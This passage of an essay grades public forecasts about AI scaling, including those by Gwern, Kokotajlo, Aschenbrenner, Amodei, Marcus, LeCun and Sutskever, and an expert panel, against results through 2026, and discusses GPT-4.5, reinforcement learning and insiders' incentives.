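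The panel's best-known result calls for more caution. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panelists had actually been estimating what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone 99 percent sure of it, so the answer isn't a probability. The institute corrected its report's wording. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which could push answers upwards. A report co-author replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that most of the panel's questions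 are ordinary and checkable.

Individuals who study AI closely have also been too cautious this year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog that Cotra helped to found, reviews predictions from mid-January. One was about how long a software task models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. By early March, the forecast for the whole of 2026 already seemed clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI systems couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of new AI proofs, the author at first thought this prediction had clearly failed too, but later found it more ambiguous.

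The panel's forecasts about compute no longer look out of line with what companies are building. Panelists forecast the total capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert forecast was 92 gigawatts and the median superforecaster's was 86, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both are within the International Energy Agency's projections of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The experts' figure implies growth of about 17 percent a year, but the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have been growing much faster. These data centres also run ordinary websites and business software, and a company can devote a growing share of their capacity to one training run. A panelist could therefore be right about total capacity and still underestimate the largest training run, as forecasters did in 2022.

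## Public claims that scaling would continue or stall

Forecasts in published essays about scaling are harder to grade than tournament forecasts. Tournament organisers write the questions and keep everyone's answers, while essayists choose their own claims and rarely say what result would prove them wrong. But essays also give the reasons for a forecast, and some essayists took a position when few researchers had one.

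### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

After OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that larger networks might be enough for general intelligence. Under the strong version, researchers need only find a network design that can grow, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train bigger networks on more data. Under the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, though they can enlarge each part with compute.

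Gwern based his argument on what a model must learn to predict text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, and further gains are tiny. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for a named person lowers the average by less than 0.02 bits, although readers would notice a wrong one. Gwern inferred that the last small reductions require the most reasoning. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model that predicted text this well could replace people in any text-writing job.

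That benchmark has proved unreliable. In the test by Shlegeris and colleagues, even a small version of GPT-3 predicted words better than people did, but it could not do most writing jobs.

Gwern also made a numerical forecast by extending GPT-3's published curve to a thousand times the compute:

GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

1,000 times more: 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24.

He compared GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats, so he thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3 and that this further fall of 28 percent was a smaller step. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, and GPT-3 had reduced it by only about 25 percent. The correction helps his case, because the next step would be slightly larger than the one that had impressed him. Nobody outside the laboratories can check the predicted loss of 1.24, because the laboratories haven't published a larger model's loss on the same text.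 The formula also sets no minimum loss, so its prediction for a model that large is probably too low.

He was confident that new abilities would keep appearing. When he asked which ones the lower loss would bring, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

He was less successful at forecasting what companies would do. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and suggested watching whether other laboratories joined in. By late October 2020, no other laboratory had trained a model close to GPT-3's size. Several had by May 2022, when he wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. A race began after ChatGPT was released.

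In the follow-up, Gwern also made predictions for the next two years, which he later annotated. He correctly expected progress in generated video and large gains from letting models write out their reasoning. He also expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, and he calls this his most important wrong prediction. He expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by slightly altered pictures, but noted in 2025 that nobody had proved this and that researchers had abandoned the question.

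### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, five months after his thought experiment about a trillion times more compute, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote that by 2024 the largest training run would have used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that companies would be refining their models instead of training much bigger ones. Epoch AI later estimated that training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra and 4 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1. GPT-3 had used 3 × 10²³, so Kokotajlo forecast the roughly 160-fold increase almost exactly.

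In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded 35 predictions he found in the story for 2022 to 2024. By his yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. The story was less accurate about later years. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were right, compared with seven of the sixteen for 2024, and five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024.

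This is an impressive record for such a detailed forecast. But Kokotajlo hadn't written it as a list of predictions, so Spicer had to decide which sentences counted. Other reviews came from people close to Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" before listing exceptions, but its author, Scott Alexander, had just written a new scenario with him. According to that post, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted American chip export controls later than they came, and expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Kokotajlo evaluated the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

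### Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. In June, he claimed it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He made the claim in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he added up orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

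| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, probably about 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, probably about 5 |

He treated a third kind of improvement separately and called it "unhobbling". It covers techniques for getting more out of an already trained model, such as training on human feedback, written-out reasoning and tool use.

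The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument follows the addition. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and inferred that another increase of the same size would produce something like an expert. Nobody has measured AI ability in school years, and even if the comparison were sound, the second increase might not improve ability as much as the first. He admitted that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if laboratories ran out of text to train on.

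His shorter-term predictions did well. He expected models to match PhD-level experts on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, within a generation or two. Three months later, OpenAI's o1 passed them on the hardest part of the test. He also argued that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to check their own work and use far more inference compute, which is roughly how OpenAI made o1. Hardware is also on schedule: Colossus 2 could already provide more than the hundredfold increase in compute he thought very likely.

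Two reviews of his predictions appeared this year. For *How did Leo do* (2026), Jamie Harris asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to check the main claims against evidence up to March. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a mid-year scorecard named after his essay, judged three predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. Its author discloses that AI probably generated more than 30 percent of the text. Both reviews are useful lists of claims, but they rely so much on AI that they are a poor substitute for independent judgment. His forecast about AI researchers has until the end of 2027 to come true.

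### Amodei's forecasts from inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped measure the growth of training runs when he was at OpenAI. In a podcast interview in August 2023, he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. His forecast was probably about right. In a 2025 Turing test, most judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, though their conversations lasted only five minutes.

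Situational Awareness quotes his 2024 guess that the shortage of text "will not be a blocker". Progress has continued since, so the guess has held up so far.

His most useful claim includes an amount of hardware. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about the date, but he will have been wrong about what the compute can do only if companies have that many chips by then.

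One of Amodei's shorter-term forecasts failed as he stated it. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He later said the first part had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. It hadn't come true across the software industry, where adoption depends on much more than a model's ability. Amodei could see how his own staff worked, and he seems to have expected everyone else to follow much faster than they did.

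### Marcus and the wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were observations that might stop holding. He cited research showing that gains from larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

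Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus also cited a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program built from hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He wanted systems that combined the two approaches.

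He was more cautious in the text than in the title. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", and gave no score or date by which to test the claim. Even so, two of his four measures soon improved substantially. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent on the MATH benchmark less than four months after the article, and GPT-4 set new records on general exams about a year after it. Minerva had extra mathematical training as well as size, so its result doesn't show what size alone would have achieved.

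He was closer to right about truthfulness, which more pretraining compute did little to improve. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common falsehoods, and most of the improvement came from later training on human feedback.

Marcus had given a similar warning in 2018, when he wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and said he had anticipated this in 2012. A forecaster who repeats the same warning for ten years will look right whenever progress slows, so the date of each warning matters. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That is easier to defend than a claim about hitting a wall, because no amount of progress short of general intelligence would disprove it.

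Marcus has since made more precise forecasts. He predicted that in 2024 several models would reach about GPT-4's level and that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint. Both predictions were right, but he did not foresee o1. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if it doesn't, and Marcus pays $2,000 if it does. At those odds the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91 percent sure that AI will succeed.

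Other sceptics said more about what larger models would lack. The 2021 paper that introduced the MATH benchmark warned that simply enlarging models would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning if trends continued, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. This was partly right, because much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that bigger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". Those predictions are hard to reconcile with AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

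### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted neural networks and learning from raw data. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses his comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning without labels is the cake and reinforcement learning is only the cherry. But he objected to using text as the main source of data. He argued that people and animals learn how the physical world works mostly by watching and acting in it, and that machines need to build such "world models" too.

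In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun gave the example that when somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT users were getting the right answer. LeCun was right that people seldom write such things down, but he underestimated how much a model can infer from what they do write.

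In lectures from 2023 he added a mathematical argument. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

The argument that long answers should almost always fail assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Under those assumptions, with an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 0.005 percent. This correctly describes a model that can't correct itself, but reinforcement learning has made that description less accurate. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and they have solved olympiad problems with very long chains of reasoning.

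His broader claim, that scaling up language models won't produce human-level intelligence, remains open and is becoming harder to test, because developers now train the leading models on images and through trial and error as well as on text. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that builds world models, so he now has a commercial interest in that claim.

### Sutskever changes his forecast

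Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, had been one of the strongest believers in scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying in 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

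A year later, in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but that he didn't believe it would transform everything. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thought the field was returning to an age of research.

Sutskever had argued the opposite for years and knew the experiments from the inside, which are reasons to take his claim seriously, but he also had a commercial interest in it. He had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had much less compute than the largest laboratories and needed investors to believe that ideas matter more than the number of chips. His claim was also only about enlarging the existing recipe. A laboratory with a hundred times the compute could run many more experiments to find a better one, and he said that research would benefit from big computers.

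### GPT-4.5 and the slowdown dispute

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". In December, a week after Sutskever's conference talk, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on FrontierMath than earlier models.

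OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company didn't disclose the model's training compute, but its researchers later said they had aimed for ten times GPT-4's effective compute and reached that target. In its own results, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its everyday model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
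| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so pretraining still helped. The largest gains were in competition mathematics and factual questions. Reinforcement learning made a smaller model much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics, though it knew far fewer facts. Many users saw little difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o in ordinary conversation, and when OpenAI compared the two on everyday questions, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers only 57 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per word of input as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

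A model can be a disappointing product even if its loss falls as much as its scaling law predicts. By the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold rise in compute halves the part of the loss above the floor, so a tenfold rise cuts it by just under 30 percent. Nobody had published a forecast of how much difference users would notice from such a fall. The press reports compared Orion with hopes inside OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether those hopes were too high or the model was worse than it should have been.

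In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model overall. Its researchers explained that OpenAI was still spending relatively little on reinforcement learning, so increasing that was a cheaper and faster way to improve a model than another very large pretraining run. They expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Epoch AI also estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 had gone to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models.

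Both sides could therefore claim support. OpenAI had just released a better model with a smaller pretraining run, which fit the critics' claim that bigger runs were losing their value. But companies were also using more compute than ever, for reinforcement learning, experiments and long answers, and advocates had said that more compute would keep producing better models. The two sides disagreed partly because some people used "scaling" to mean bigger pretraining runs and others used it to mean more compute of any kind. GPT-4.5 suggests that pretraining had become poor value compared with a newer method that nobody had yet pushed very far. It doesn't support the stronger claim that pretraining had stopped working.

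That advantage can't last indefinitely. A company that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold twice before it equals the original total. After that, further gains require more chips or better methods. Epoch AI made this point in May 2025 and thought the fast phase might end within about a year.

### What the models of 2026 add

The best evidence on training runs this year comes from people who had forecast rapid growth. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026 by AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, found that compute had grown mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The organisation's best guess was that no company had yet used more compute in a single run than GPT-4.5 did, but it stressed that it was extremely uncertain. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year,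 the long-term rate Epoch AI measures, it would by then have been about five times the size of GPT-4.5's.

Models still improved quickly. By early March, they could apparently complete longer software tasks than one careful observer had forecast in January for the whole year. If AI Futures Project is right, nearly all the progress in the year after GPT-4.5 came without a larger training run. This counts against both those who thought progress depended on one and those who took GPT-4.5's reception as a sign that progress was ending.

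The newest models could settle part of the dispute, because Epoch AI had expected GPT-6 to bring a return to larger training runs. But OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders who see the model's scores can't tell whether a larger run produced them.

Few people in this dispute said what would change their minds, so the middle column below gives the result that would most naturally count against each claim.

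| Claim | What would refute it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2020: larger networks keep gaining abilities | A much larger, well-trained model with no new abilities | Not refuted, but methods changed as well |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: largest run near 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2024 | A figure several times higher or lower | Correct by Epoch AI's estimates |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling may be near its limits on reasoning and truthfulness | Large gains on both from bigger models | Reasoning improved greatly; truthfulness needed other training |
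| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text learns that an object moves with its table | A model that reliably gets it right | Refuted |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI researcher's work plausible by 2027 | Little progress towards it by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025: smarter than almost all people with millions of chips | The chips but no such system | Open |
| Sutskever, 2025: a hundredfold increase won't transform everything | A transformation from the same recipe enlarged | Open |

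Most of the claims that anyone can already judge are narrow. Aschenbrenner's is especially hard to refute because he called an outcome plausible, which can be true even if the outcome never happens.

### Do the best forecasters keep their forecasts private?

Katzke (2024) argued in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. A commenter in an online discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament thought that the people best at predicting AI progress mostly work at leading laboratories, because the details behind a good forecast are often trade secrets or dangerous to spread. The commenter argued that inferring these people's beliefs from what they say and do would probably give better estimates than another such tournament.

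Laboratory staff know the loss curves of unreleased models, the size of the next training run and which experiments failed. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, while outsiders didn't know the model's size. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, said he had noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. A tournament without such experts is weak evidence of what the best-informed people would have forecast.

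Working inside a lab doesn't seem to be enough to forecast scaling well. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, staff at Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and talent in 2020 but didn't believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did. Gwern had only public graphs but turned out to be closer to the truth. Kokotajlo was also an outsider when he wrote his 2021 scenario, and joined OpenAI the following year. In Gwern's account, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Insiders probably have the largest advantage when forecasting their own next model, and a much smaller one when forecasting what the public will do with it.

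Companies' actions are also hard to read as forecasts, because a bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a training run that would earn $20 billion if scaling works and nothing if it doesn't. The run is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 5 percent. Gwern made a similar argument in 2020, that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's methods and so had little to lose by betting on scale. A very large chip order shows that a company takes scaling seriously, but not whether it thinks the chance of success is 10 percent or 90 percent.

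Insiders have a financial reason to sound confident. Amodei and Altman have to persuade investors to pay for ever larger data centres. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched his essay alongside a new investment fund for artificial general intelligence. Running a fund can be a sign of sincerity, since the manager does badly if the forecast is wrong, but the manager also earns fees from people the essay convinces. The critics have financial interests too. Sutskever and LeCun run companies that depend on other approaches, and Marcus sells books about the limits of current AI.

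These interests make it unwise to treat agreement among insiders as several independent opinions, though they don't make any of the forecasts false. People who believe in scaling are more likely to join a laboratory that practises it, and those who stop believing in it may leave. The public then hears mostly from founders, whose job includes raising money, and from former employees with striking stories.

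None of this would matter much if laboratories published scores for their forecasts, which they could do without revealing secrets. Before a training run, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast, a short code that hides the text but no longer matches if anyone changes it. After releasing the model, it could publish the forecast so that outsiders could check it against the hash and the results. Outsiders could also count the forecasts it kept hidden, because each would have a public hash. OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-4 but published them only after it had the results.
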